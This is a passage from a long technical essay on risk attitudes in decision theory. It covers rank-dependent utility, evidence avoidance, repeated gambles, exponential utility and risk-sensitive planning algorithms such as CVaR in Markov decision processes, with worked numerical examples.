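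Violating this principle affects how an agent values information. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, start from a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose that an expected-utility maximiser can look at evidence without giving up anything it values, and that it will respond to the evidence rationally. Then it never expects to do worse by looking before it chooses, and it expects to do better if the evidence might lead it to a better choice.

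The proof is short. Let a be the option that the agent would choose without the evidence, and let e₁, …, eₙ be the possible results of looking. After each result, the agent picks the option that is then best, which is at least as good as a. Therefore

P(e₁) × EU(best option given e₁) + … + P(eₙ) × EU(best option given eₙ) ≥ P(e₁) × EU(a given e₁) + … + P(eₙ) × EU(a given eₙ) = EU(a)

The final step relies on the fact that an option's expected utility is the average of its expected utilities after each possible result. Rank-dependent values don't average in this way.

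Suppose the example agent must choose between A and B, and someone offers to tell it first whether it has reached the choice point. If it learns that it has, it will take B. Listening therefore amounts to taking the risky plan. The agent would pay up to $9,900 to avoid that plan, so it will pay up to the same amount not to be told.

The agent avoids partial information that would lead it to take a gamble, but full information can't hurt it, because it can then pick the best option in every case. If someone offered to tell it the whole result, including whether B would win, it could take B when B wins and A when B loses. That would be worth 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 1.01, against 1 for the safe plan, so it would pay up to $10,000 to know.

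Other theories that permit violations of the sure-thing principle have the same problem. The economist Peter Wakker proved in 1988 that each of them sometimes advises an agent to turn down free evidence, provided that the agent predicts its later choices and doesn't bind itself to a plan.

Buchak responded in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that evidence can mislead an agent into doing something that turns out worse than what it would otherwise have done. If the example agent learns that it has reached the choice point and takes B, there is a 1% chance overall that it gets nothing where A would have paid $1 million, and a 10% chance that it gets $5 million. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities gives the gain ten times as much weight as the loss. The example agent gives the loss a weight of 1 − r(0.99) = 0.0199 and the gain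 a weight of r(0.10) = 0.01, so it doesn't think the evidence is worth the risk.

This explains the agent's behaviour, but it relies on how the agent values the evidence before receiving it. Once the agent knew that it had reached the choice point, it would think that B was the right choice and that the evidence had helped, so Buchak has to side with the agent's earlier, less informed view.

She also separated practical reasons from reasons to do with belief. Even if avoiding evidence serves an agent's aims, it might still be a failing in an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this separation fails. An inquirer wants accurate beliefs, and evidence sometimes makes a belief less accurate. If it is rational to give extra weight to bad results, an inquirer can give extra weight to the risk of a less accurate belief, and may then do better as an inquirer by avoiding the evidence. They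 leave open whether this counts against Buchak's theory or in favour of sometimes avoiding evidence.

Expected-utility maximisers can also have reason to avoid evidence if they can't always tell what their evidence is. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* describes a clock with no markings, whose single hand points in one of four directions, numbered 1 to 4. A glance narrows the hand's position to the true one and its two neighbours, but the viewer can't work out which of the three is in the middle. Someone offers the viewer a bet on "even" and a bet on "odd", each of which wins 40 cents or loses 60. If the hand points to 1, the viewer thinks that it points to 4, 1 or 2, bets on "even", and loses. A viewer who looks picks the losing bet at every other position too, so it is better not to look and not to bet. Good's theorem therefore depends on agents knowing what they have learned.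 This problem doesn't apply to the example agent, which would perfectly understand the evidence it turns down.

Ye also proves that free evidence can't harm an agent that will follow whichever available plan looked best beforehand. Evidence only adds to the plans the agent can follow, since it can always ignore what it learns. If the example agent keeps to its plan, it can learn that it has reached the choice point and still take A. Campbell-Moore and Salow call this way of avoiding harm somewhat trivial. In this case, the information is harmless because the agent has decided in advance not to use it.

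### Briggs's criticism

In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, R. A. Briggs (2020) argues that one drawback of Buchak's theory is that turning down information can leave an agent with a strategy that is worse in every case than another it could have followed. Suppose someone offers the example agent $5,000 to find out whether it has reached the choice point. The agent predicts that it would then take B, and it values the risky plan plus $5,000 at 0.9951, so it refuses and ends up with $1 million. If it had accepted the money and still taken A, it would have had $1,005,000 however the draw turned out.

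Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when a better one is available in this sense. But she says accepting the money and taking A was never available to an agent that can't control its later choices. She compares the agent's earlier and later selves to two people. Each can make the best choice given what the other will do, and they can still end up with a result that both like less than another possible one. On the standard view in game theory, neither person is irrational.

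Buchak grants that nobody can accept her theory and also hold both that rational agents treat their later choices as fixed and that they must do well over time as a whole. Briggs would give up the theory, while Buchak would give up one of the other two claims and suggests that the best solution may be for agents to keep to their plans.

Briggs also objects that Buchak's agents find ordinary decisions harder. An expected-utility maximiser can work out the value of one part of a gamble and use it wherever that part appears. The example agent can't do this. A $100 coin ticket on its own is worth $25 to it, but replacing the second flip in the two-flip plan without changing the plan's value would take a sure $41.67.

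Buchak answers that the agent can still simplify many problems. The second flip remains worth $41.67 whenever heads on the first pays at least $100, because the outcomes of the second flip are then always the worst in the plan. In Briggs's own example, someone wonders whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one, so the buyer can assess the cursed cases as a group. They can't group the yogurts with a topping this way, because some are better than the plain ones and some are worse.

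## Does facing many gambles push an agent towards expected value?

The example agent can't value one part of a gamble without knowing the rest. So if it expects to face many gambles, its attitude to each may depend on how many there are. The standard case comes from a conversation Samuelson had over lunch.

### Samuelson's colleague

In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson describes offering some colleagues a bet on a coin toss. They would win $200 if they called it correctly and lose $100 if they didn't. One of them refused because he "would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain", but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred bets have an expected gain of $5,000. He would lose money overall only if he won fewer than 34 of them, and the chance of that is less than one in 2,000.

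Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it could reach during the series. The proof works backwards from the last bet, which lowers the agent's expected utility whatever happens in the first 99, so 99 bets are better than 100. By the same reasoning, 98 are better than 99, and so on down to none.

The condition about wealth matters. Samuelson warned in a footnote that a long series may be worth taking if the agent would accept the single bet once it was richer, and if losses don't become infinitely painful when it is poorer. *Adding Risks* (Ross, 1999) shows that some expected-utility maximisers accept long series of bets that they refuse singly. But repetition can also make a bet less attractive. Whelan (2024) calculates in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk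 Aversion* that an agent with utility −1/w for wealth w must have at least $401 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, and at least $1,103 to accept eleven.

The colleague reasoned that he would almost certainly come out ahead. Samuelson objected that it is a bad rule to always choose the option more likely to leave one better off. Someone following it would accept a gamble with a 51% chance of winning $1 million and a 49% chance of losing $1 million. The rule can also produce cyclic preferences, which a trader can exploit.

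Samuelson thought the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, which would divide the original risk, whereas a hundred full-sized bets add up to a much larger risk. Any expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility function will accept a favourable bet if the stakes are small enough. The example agent will not, because it values a single bet of $1 against $2 at −25 cents, and shrinking the stakes scales that value in proportion, so it stays negative. The agent accepts only when it is offered enough bets.

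### Eight gambles together

The example agent values the $100 coin ticket at $25, so it would take $40 for sure instead. Now suppose it must choose between eight sure payments of $40 and eight tickets, each on a separate coin.

There is a convenient way to work out what the tickets are worth. With r(p) = p², the agent weights each improvement by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. That square is also the chance that two independent draws of the gamble would both do at least that well. So the agent values any gamble at the expected result of the lower of two independent draws. For a single ticket, the lower draw is $100 only if both pay, which gives 0.25 × 100 = 25. For n tickets, the value is

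V(n) = 50n × (1 − h),

where h is the chance of getting exactly n heads in 2n tosses of a fair coin. That chance is 0.5 for one ticket and about 0.196 for eight.

| Number of gambles | Sure payments | Value of the gambles together | Value per gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $25.00 | $25.00 |
| 2 | $80 | $62.50 | $31.25 |
| 7 | $280 | $276.68 | $39.53 |
| 8 | $320 | $321.45 | $40.18 |
| 100 | $4,000 | $4,718.26 | $47.18 |

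The agent still prefers the sure payments at seven gambles, but prefers the gambles at eight. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of gambles, while the typical difference between two draws of the total grows only with the square root of that number. The value per gamble therefore approaches the expected value of $50.

### One gamble at a time

The agent may not get to choose all eight gambles together. Suppose it receives one offer a day and learns each gamble's result before the next offer. On the eighth day its earlier winnings are settled, so it values the last gamble at $25 and takes the sure $40 instead. On the seventh day it can predict this choice, so it again compares a single gamble with $40. By backward induction, it refuses every gamble and receives a certain $320, although on the first morning it valued the eight gambles together at $321.45.

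The difference is small for eight gambles but $718 for a hundred. The agent would pay up to that much to bind itself to gambling every day, although it could gamble every day for free. A resolute agent avoids this cost.

The problem comes from learning the results between gambles. If all the results stayed secret until the end, the agent would take all eight gambles even without binding itself. If it held two unresolved tickets, a third would add $40.63 to the value of its holdings, and if it held seven, an eighth would add $44.77. Unresolved risks make the agent less averse to a new one, but this effect disappears once it learns how they turned out.

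### Armstrong's argument

The same pattern holds for many gambles besides coin tickets. Armstrong's *Expected utility without the independence axiom* (2009) drops independence and assumes two other things about an agent, once its utility scale is fixed:

- If a gamble's standard deviation (a measure of how widely its results spread) is small enough compared with its positive mean, the agent values it almost as highly as getting the mean for certain.
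- The agent never values a gamble with a positive mean above getting that mean for certain.

The example agent meets both conditions. It never marks a gamble down from its mean by more than about 0.71 standard deviations.

Now suppose the agent can accept or refuse each of n independent gambles, each with a mean of β > 0 and a standard deviation of at most K. Together they have a mean of nβ and a standard deviation of at most K√n, which is K/(β√n) times the mean. This ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the agent eventually values the whole set at more than, say, 99% of nβ. If it refused more than 1% of the gambles, the rest would have a mean below 99% of nβ and could be worth no more than their mean. It must therefore accept at least 99% of them. When the means differ but all exceed some fixed positive amount, the agent must accept gambles that carry nearly all of the total expected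 gain.

This gives a reason to follow expected value that doesn't depend on traders. In the comments on Armstrong's post, one reader argued that people who make the Allais choices would return to maximising expected utility if they faced many lotteries. Another replied that averaging over many gambles doesn't protect against a money pump in which nobody ever plays the gambles.

The theorem assumes that the agent evaluates all the gambles as a whole, so it doesn't cover an agent that decides each day by backward induction. Its conclusion can also fail when the gambles are not independent or their spread has no upper limit.

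If one coin decided all eight tickets, the agent would get $800 or nothing. It would value that at $200, so it would take the $320 instead. Zhao gives a similar warning about Samuelson's bet in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Zhao adds that uncertainty about which moral theory is true can't average out either, since the same theory is true on every occasion.

Growing stakes have a similar effect. Suppose the prize starts at $100 and doubles with each gamble, and the sure alternative is always 40% of the prize. Each prize is then bigger than all the earlier ones combined. The example agent values the whole series of gambles at less than a third of the total prize money, however long the series is, so it prefers the sure payments.

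Repetition can also fail to push an agent towards expected value when gambles compound, because each result changes the next stake. The earlier bet adds 50% to the stake on heads and removes 40% on tails. If the example agent starts with $100 and stakes everything each round, it values one round at $82.50 and two rounds at $74.81. Repetition makes the bet worse for this agent, although its expected wealth rises with every round.

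### Thoma's long-run argument

Buchak's theory seems to make sense of people like Samuelson's colleague. The example agent values one of Samuelson's bets at −$25, two together at −$12.50 and three together at $9.38, so it refuses one or two and accepts three or more. But Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this success undermines the theory, because nobody faces just one gamble in a lifetime.

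Her examples are ordinary choices that people make hundreds of times. One is between cycling to work, which always takes the same time, and taking a train that may be early or late. Another is between a dependable but bland restaurant and one that is sometimes excellent and sometimes bad.

Thoma then combines two assumptions. The first is that the agent is resolute, as many critics of expected utility theory recommend as a defence against sure losses. The second is that a decision based on a narrow description of the problem is rational only if the agent can justifiably believe that it would decide the same way after considering everything relevant. The philosopher James Joyce defended a principle of this kind for single decisions, and Thoma extends it to an agent's future choices. Those choices are relevant to a resolute agent because it is choosing a plan for all of them.

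On Buchak's theory, any two risky choices affect each other's value, even if their results are independent and concern different goods. If the commute and lunch choices have the same utilities as Samuelson's bet, the agent cycles to work when it considers two commutes together, but takes the train when it also considers lunch. When it considers the thousands of small risks in a whole life, it acts almost like an expected-utility maximiser. The cautious choices that the theory was meant to justify are then mistakes caused by considering too few decisions at once.

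A defender could let the agent choose how far ahead to look, or let it depart from its plans. Thoma replies that the same function r would then fit almost any behaviour. A very cautious agent could accept Samuelson's bet by considering its whole life at once, and a bolder one could refuse it by considering one day at a time. The function would no longer describe a steady attitude to risk and would give the agent little guidance.

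Zhao makes a related argument about moral decisions. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people, and officials can either save 400 for certain or take an even chance of saving everyone or no one. Many people would choose the safe response. But if officials faced a hundred independent cases like this, always taking the risky response would have only a 2.8% chance of saving no more lives than always taking the safe one. Zhao concludes that all but extraordinarily risk-averse people would prefer a policy of always choosing the higher expected value, and that individual choices should follow the best policy. The cases needn't be identical, so the argument can apply even to a decision that will never come up again.

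### How much risk aversion survives

Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, gives these arguments a firmer mathematical basis but rejects their conclusion. He proves that a rank-dependent agent with a continuous r will rank the option with the higher expected value above the other when both are combined with enough other independent gambles of limited spread. But the number of gambles needed depends on the options and on the agent.

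In Wilkinson's main example, one charity cures one person of blindness for certain, while another has a 1% chance of curing 101. An agent that maximises the expected square root of the number cured prefers the sure cure until it faces the choice more than 2,540 times. For r(p) = p², the lower-of-two-draws method, the switch comes at about 321,000 donations, not at 11 as Wilkinson states. This method values eleven of the risky donations at only about 1.1 cures, against 11 for the safe ones. The correction helps Wilkinson's case, since nobody makes 321,000 donations.

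Some differences from expected value maximisation remain however many gambles an agent faces. If two options have the same expected value, a risk-averse agent prefers the safer one however often the choice recurs. A lifetime of small risks also does little to change a decision with very high stakes. If the example agent also held a hundred unresolved $100 tickets, it would value one more at $48.59, but it would still value an even chance of $1 million at only about $250,000. Wilkinson's examples of high-stakes decisions include President Truman's decision to use nuclear weapons and the agronomist Norman Borlaug's decision to research new kinds of wheat. He argues that, in ethics, these are the decisions a theory most needs to get right.

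This is a good reply to the claim that the two theories are practically the same. It does little to undermine Thoma's conclusion, because she limits it to small gambles.

In response, Wilkinson suggests that people who are mildly cautious in everyday decisions have a more extreme function r than we thought. This has a strange consequence for one-off choices. To prefer a hundred payments of $40 to a hundred coin tickets, an agent with utility linear in money would need something like r(p) = p³⁰. If it faced no other risks, it would then value a single $100 coin ticket at about a ten-millionth of a dollar. Wilkinson could say that nobody is ever free of other risks, but it is hard to call this attitude moderate.

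Giving up resolute choice doesn't always restore risk aversion either. In the $40 example, the agent refused every gamble because its later choices carried no risk. Wilkinson shows that if the safer option is slightly risky too, an agent that plans by backward induction can face enough unresolved risk to follow expected value in its early decisions. It becomes cautious towards the end. He compares this to the usual advice to move savings into safer investments as retirement approaches.

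### Many copies choosing alike

The gambles don't have to be spread over time if many agents make the same choice at once. Suppose eight copies of the example agent each choose between $40 and their own coin ticket, and each cares only about the total the eight receive together. If they are certain to choose the same way, they are in effect choosing between $320 and eight tickets worth $321.45. No copy learns another's result before choosing, so backward induction doesn't apply.

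Whether a copy should reason like this depends on whether it should follow evidential or causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, an agent judges an option by what it should expect if it takes that option, including what its choice indicates about things it can't influence. Under causal decision theory, it considers only what the choice would bring about, so a copy treats the other seven choices as settled. If it expects the others to take the $40, it does too. If it expects them to gamble, it also gambles, because an eighth ticket adds $44.77.

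In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022), Wilkinson applies the evidential version to moral choices. In a large universe, many other agents resemble us and face similar decisions, so our choices are evidence about theirs. If outcomes matter equally wherever they occur, and their values add up across places, then an evidentialist should compare many independent repetitions of each option.

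With a finite number of other agents, this argument has the same exceptions as the argument from repetition over time. Wilkinson thinks it succeeds if there are infinitely many other agents, as several leading theories in cosmology suggest. To compare two infinite totals, he adds up the value within some distance of a starting point and lets that distance grow. One total is better if it eventually stays ahead from every starting point. With probability 1, the option with the higher expected value produces the better total, so an agent will prefer that option however much it dislikes risk. The result still holds if some agents tend to choose the opposite of what we choose, as long as they are a minority.

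Wilkinson leaves open whether this is a reason to accept expected value or to reject evidential decision theory. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about its own results. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers instances of one AI model that care about payments to other instances as much as payments to themselves, and instances that don't care about payments to others at all. Even if the instances care equally about all payments, the argument requires their gambles to be independent. If they all rely on the same mistaken forecast, they will win or lose together.

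### An agent that ignores repetition

One attitude to risk stays the same however many independent gambles an agent faces. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) maximises the expectation of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is its wealth and α, which is above zero, measures how risk-averse it is. The certainty equivalent of a gamble X is then

C(X) = −(1/α) × ln E[e^(−αX)]

where E stands for the expectation and ln for the natural logarithm. If X and Y are independent, the expectation of e^(−α(X + Y)) is the product of the expectations of e^(−αX) and e^(−αY). The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so C(X + Y) = C(X) + C(Y).

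With α = 0.01, the $100 coin ticket is worth −100 × ln(0.5 + 0.5e⁻¹), or about $37.99, to this agent, so it takes the $40, as the example agent does. Eight independent tickets are worth eight times as much, or $303.91, which is less than $320, so it still takes the cash. Its choice doesn't depend on whether it decides on all eight at once or one a day, whether it learns the results in between, how rich it is, or what independent risks it already faces. The plan that is best at the start is also the one it will want to follow each day.

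The package principle therefore holds for this agent when bets are independent, but not when they hedge each other. A ticket on heads and a ticket on tails of the same coin are worth $37.99 each to it, but $100 together.

CARA also shows that Armstrong's argument depends on strong assumptions. As the number of tickets grows, the spread of their total payout becomes tiny compared with its mean, but the CARA agent still values them at only 76% of that mean. It would take $40,000 for certain over a thousand tickets with an expected total of $50,000, even though the chance that the tickets would pay less than $40,000 is below one in a billion. Zhao counts exponential utility functions like this one as extraordinarily risk-averse. With α = 0.01, the agent would rather lose $700 for certain than face a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $1,400.

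How extreme this looks depends on the stakes and on α. Forethought, which proposes training AI agents to approximate CARA, also considers a coefficient of 0.000001. An agent with that coefficient is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001. It would value the $100 ticket at just over $49.99 but still be very cautious about gambles worth many millions.

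## Which risk attitudes can a step-by-step planning algorithm follow?

The CARA agent, unlike the example agent, can find and follow its best plan one step at a time. This difference matters for planning software, which usually works by backward induction, a method that assumes the agent can value each step without looking at the rest of the plan.

### Solving a plan backwards

Researchers usually model a problem with many steps as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in one of several states, such as a robot's position in a building, and chooses an action. The agent then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent's return is the sum of its rewards. A policy specifies an action for every state at every step.

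Even a small problem has a vast number of policies. With 10 states, two actions and 20 steps, there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. An algorithm can find the one with the highest expected return without comparing them all. It uses the Bellman equation, which Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, give in this form:

Qₕ(x, a) = E[Rₕ(x, a)] + Σ pₕ(x, a, x′) × (the highest Qₕ₊₁(x′, a′) for any action a′)

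Here Qₕ(x, a) is the value of taking action a in state x at step h and choosing as well as possible afterwards. Rₕ is the reward, and pₕ(x, a, x′) is the chance of moving to state x′. The sum is over all possible next states. Values after the last step are zero, so the algorithm can calculate the last step's values, use them for the step before, and so on back to the start. In the small problem it needs only 400 values.

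Step-by-step planning can maximise expected return because the expected return of a plan is the average of its expected returns after each possible next state. Improving the plan in one branch therefore always improves the whole plan, so the best action in a state never depends on what would have happened in other branches. The agent can also ignore rewards it has already earned, because they add the same amount to every option.

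An ordinary expected-utility maximiser may have only the first of these advantages. Suppose the square-root agent can take either $40 or a coin-flip ticket that pays $100 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, it takes the $40 (expected utility 6.32 against 5). If it has already earned $100, it takes the ticket (12.07 against 11.83). Its algorithm therefore has to treat the running total as part of the state. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces this technique, called state augmentation, at least to a 1977 paper on expected utility.

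### A reversal under conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst half of all cases. Banking regulators use it, and it is one of the most popular measures in research on cautious planning. An agent that maximises CVaR over the worst half of cases ignores the better half. In the rank-dependent formula, this agent has r(p) = 0 for p up to 1/2 and r(p) = 2p − 1 above that.

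Suppose a coin flip pays $200 on tails. On heads, the agent chooses between $40 for certain and a ticket with a 50% chance of paying $100. The table gives certainty equivalents in dollars.

| | Plan to take $40 | Plan to take the ticket | $40, after heads | Ticket, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 120 | 125 | 40 | 50 |
| CVaR, worst half | 40 | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| Example agent | 80 | 81.25 | 40 | 25 |
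| CARA, α = 0.01 | 90.92 | 89.25 | 40 | 37.99 |

Before the flip, the worst half of cases is the heads cases, so the CVaR agent values the ticket plan at the ticket's average payout, $50. After heads, the worst half is the cases in which the ticket pays nothing, so the agent prefers the $40. The example agent also reverses its preference, by a smaller margin, but the other two agents do not.

Solving the Bellman equation can't find the CVaR agent's best plan. If the algorithm starts with the choice after heads, it picks the $40 and discards the ticket, although the ticket plan is worth $10 more when valued from the start.

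### Re-optimising and nested risk measures

The simplest remedy, called naive choice, is to recompute the best plan at every step. The agent sets out to take the ticket, changes its mind after heads, and ends up with the plan worth $40. Predicting the change doesn't help, because the agent then knows it will take the $40. It would pay up to $10 in advance to have that option removed, just as the sophisticated agent in the example paid to have a free exchange withdrawn.

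Some learning algorithms have the same fault. Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, and its distributional version estimates the whole probability distribution of returns from each state instead of only the average. Some methods use these estimates to pick the action with the best CVaR in each state. According to *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026), Lim and Malik showed in 2022 that such methods can settle on a policy that is best neither for the CVaR of the total return nor for a measure that applies CVaR step by step. Marthe and colleagues prove that distributional methods can estimate the CVaR of a given policy as accurately as one likes if they store enough detail about the distribution, so the problem isn't a lack of information. They also note that choosing actions by their CVaR in each state sometimes speeds up learning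 or raises the average return, perhaps because it changes what the software explores.

Another remedy is to change the objective so that working backwards is correct by definition. A nested risk measure applies CVaR, or some other measure, to the last step, treats the result as a sure amount, applies the measure again to the step before, and so on. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) derives counterparts of the Bellman equation for such measures. Nested measures are time-consistent, as *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) defines the term: if two plans have the same immediate cost and one is at least as good from the next step on, whatever happens, then it is at least as good now. In the coin problem, the nested agent values the ticket plan at $0 and the other at $40, so it prefers the $40 both before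 and after the flip.

However, the nested value no longer describes the worst half of final results. Suppose the agent holds ten $100 coin tickets and sees the results one at a time. Each ticket pays nothing in the worst half of its cases, so the nested value of all ten is zero, and the agent would give them up for $1. The chance that all ten pay nothing is one in 1,024, and their total payout averages about $377 over the worst half of cases. Designers could use a larger fraction of cases at each step, but no fixed fraction per step corresponds to a fixed fraction of the final results for every plan.

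A nested measure also depends on when the agent receives information. If someone flipped all ten coins in secret and announced only the total, there would be a single step, and the agent would value the tickets at $377. It would therefore pay up to $377 to learn nothing until the end. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, treat the timing of information as part of a risk, so two payoffs with the same probabilities can differ in risk if one becomes known earlier than the other. That is reasonable for a bank that has to hold reserves in the meantime, but harder to accept for an agent that has nothing to decide while it waits and cares only about the final sum.

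### Adding a threshold to the state

The remaining remedy keeps the original objective and gives the algorithm more to remember. It relies on a formula by the mathematicians Rockafellar and Uryasev, which turns CVaR into an ordinary expectation with one extra number to choose. For returns X and a worst fraction q,

CVaR(X) = the maximum over z of z − (1/q) × E[shortfall of X below z]

where the shortfall is z − X if X is below z, and otherwise zero. For any fixed threshold z, the agent only has to minimise an expected shortfall, and it can do that backwards. It then repeats the calculation for other thresholds and keeps the best. In the coin problem, with q = 0.5, this gives the following.

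| Threshold z | Expected shortfall, taking $40 | Expected shortfall, taking the ticket | Best value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| $80 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| $100 | 30 | 25 | 50 |
| $200 | 80 | 75 | 50 |

With a threshold of $100, the agent still prefers the ticket after heads, because the ticket falls short by $50 on average and the sure payment falls short by $60. So it keeps to its first plan and gets the full value of $50.

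Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, proved that this method works in general, including for problems with no last step if the agent discounts later rewards. They add the threshold to the state and reduce it by each reward as it comes in. (They write in terms of costs, so their signs are reversed.) If heads had first paid $30, the remaining threshold would be $70. The best policy needs no other information about the past, so a resolute agent can keep track of this one number instead of remembering chances that no longer exist.

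Bäuerle and Ott also explain why the reversal goes away. Once the threshold is fixed, the agent maximises the expectation of an ordinary utility function, which rises with money up to the threshold and is flat above it, so branches it has already missed don't affect its choices. The agent uses CVaR only at the start, when it chooses the threshold by considering the whole problem. This is a programmed version of resolute choice, and it has the same weakness. If the software searched for a new threshold after heads, it would set it at $40 and take the sure payment.

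A simulated casino shows how much depends on the fraction the designers choose. A gambler starts with 5 units of money and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. Before each game, the gambler can bet any whole number of units, up to everything they have. Bäuerle and Ott computed the best policy for several choices of this fraction and ran each policy 100,000 times. Each column gives the average final capital over a different worst-performing fraction of the runs.

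| Policy that is best for | Worst 88% | Worst 51% | Worst 8% | Worst 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 88% | 36.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst 51% | 17.65 | 12.31 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Worst 8% | 5.94 | 5.90 | 5.36 | 3.96 |
| Worst 2.5% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The first policy bets everything every time and ends with either 160 units or none, while the last never bets. A gambler who wanted a good average result in the worst half of cases but used the first policy would average 0 units in those cases instead of about 12.

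The method is slow because each trial threshold requires solving a whole decision problem, and the running total can take any value, which makes the set of states very large. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same kind of state to study how much data an agent needs to plan for such objectives. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) combines the running total, which it calls "stock", with estimates of the whole distribution of returns. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) applies the technique to training AI systems. It learns a reward function from people's comparisons, some of which may be wrong, and passes it to a planner that maximises CVaR.

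Software that learns by trial and error has two further difficulties. In the problem with the threshold, every reward is zero until the last step, as *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out, so the software gets little guidance along the way. CVaR also ranks many plans equally. If tails offered another $50 for free, the agent in the coin problem wouldn't care whether it took the money, because the worst half of cases would be no better. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) finds that a learner can't tell such tied actions apart, and recommends giving some weight to the average return as well. That would also fix a defect in the objective, since an agent that is indifferent to a free $50 isn't behaving sensibly, even if nobody can exploit that indifference.

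The example agent can use a version of this method too. In 2021 Bäuerle and Glauner extended it to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaR over different fractions. The example agent's valuation is one of these, because for any gamble it equals the average of CVaR over all worst fractions q from 0 to 1, weighted by 2q. So an algorithm can carry out the example agent's best plan, but it has to choose a whole utility function at the start instead of one threshold.

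### Adding a risk budget to the state

Alternatively, the agent can carry forward a risk budget, which is the fraction of the remaining cases that it counts as the worst. In the coin problem, the budget starts at 50%. If the agent plans to take the ticket, the worst half of the cases all follow heads, so after heads the budget rises to 100%. The agent then compares the plain averages, $50 and $40, and takes the ticket. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a 2016 result by Godin that, under certain technical conditions, a plan with the best overall CVaR is consistent with a CVaR whose fraction changes along the way. Working out how the fraction should change isn't easy.

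Researchers hoped to get the budgets from a formula that splits CVaR between the possible next states:

CVaR at fraction q = the minimum over shares w of Σ wₛ × (CVaR in state s at fraction q × wₛ/pₛ)

where pₛ is the chance of state s and wₛ is the share of the worst cases that pass through it. The shares add up to 1, and no fraction may exceed 1. In 2015 Chow and colleagues built a planning algorithm on this formula, and many others adopted it. A budget always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to handle than a running total, and a single calculation seemed to give the best policy for every starting fraction.

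The formula is correct for a policy that is already fixed. But Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that it can fail when the algorithm is also choosing the policy. In their example, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and cares about the worst half of cases. In one state it gets 10. In the other it can take 0 or accept a gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 100 and a 40% chance of losing 50.

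If the agent takes the 0, the worst half of its outcomes averages 0. If it gambles, the worst half averages −14, so it should take the 0. The algorithm instead values the best plan at 4, which no plan achieves. It gets 4 by assuming that 60% of the worst half passes through the state with the choice. The true share is 100% if the agent takes the 0 and 40% if it gambles. The algorithm lets the agent pick the best action for each assumed share, but the action determines the share. At 60% the two actions tie, so the calculation does not rule out the gamble.

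Using a finer grid of budgets doesn't remove the error. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that have it, and note that researchers had applied the approach to motion planning for automated vehicles. Methods that track the running total avoid the error, and so does a corrected version of the budget method for value at risk. Value at risk depends only on the result at the edge of the worst fraction, not on the average beyond it.

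Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the algorithm's figure is never below the true CVaR of the policy it describes, so its errors always make a policy look safer than it is. They also showed that a single policy cannot always be optimal for every starting fraction. In one small problem with three actions, the best action differs for starting fractions of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the agent's budget is 0.5 in all three cases when it has to choose. A rule that uses only the state and the budget therefore cannot choose the best action in every case. Godbout and Durand advise designers to train a separate policy for each level of caution they need.

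### Why exponential utility is special

An agent with exponential utility needs none of these additions. Howard and Matheson showed in 1972 that an agent with CARA preferences can use the Bellman equation almost unchanged, replacing each average with the CARA certainty equivalent. In the coin problem, the agent with α = 0.01 chooses $40 after heads, and then values an even chance of $40 and $200 at $90.92, the same value it gets by evaluating the plan as a whole.

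Marthe, Garivier and Vernade proved that hardly any other objective has this advantage. They consider an algorithm that works backwards and keeps the full distribution of returns for each state, so it throws away as little as possible. They ask which objectives it optimises exactly in every Markov decision process, under these conditions:

- The number of steps is finite, and the agent doesn't discount later rewards.
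- The objective depends only on the probability distribution of the return.
- The objective is continuous, so a slight shift in the distribution changes its value only slightly.

A step-by-step planning algorithm can optimise only expected return, exponential utility (which may be risk-averse or risk-seeking), and any objective that ranks all return distributions the same way as one of these.

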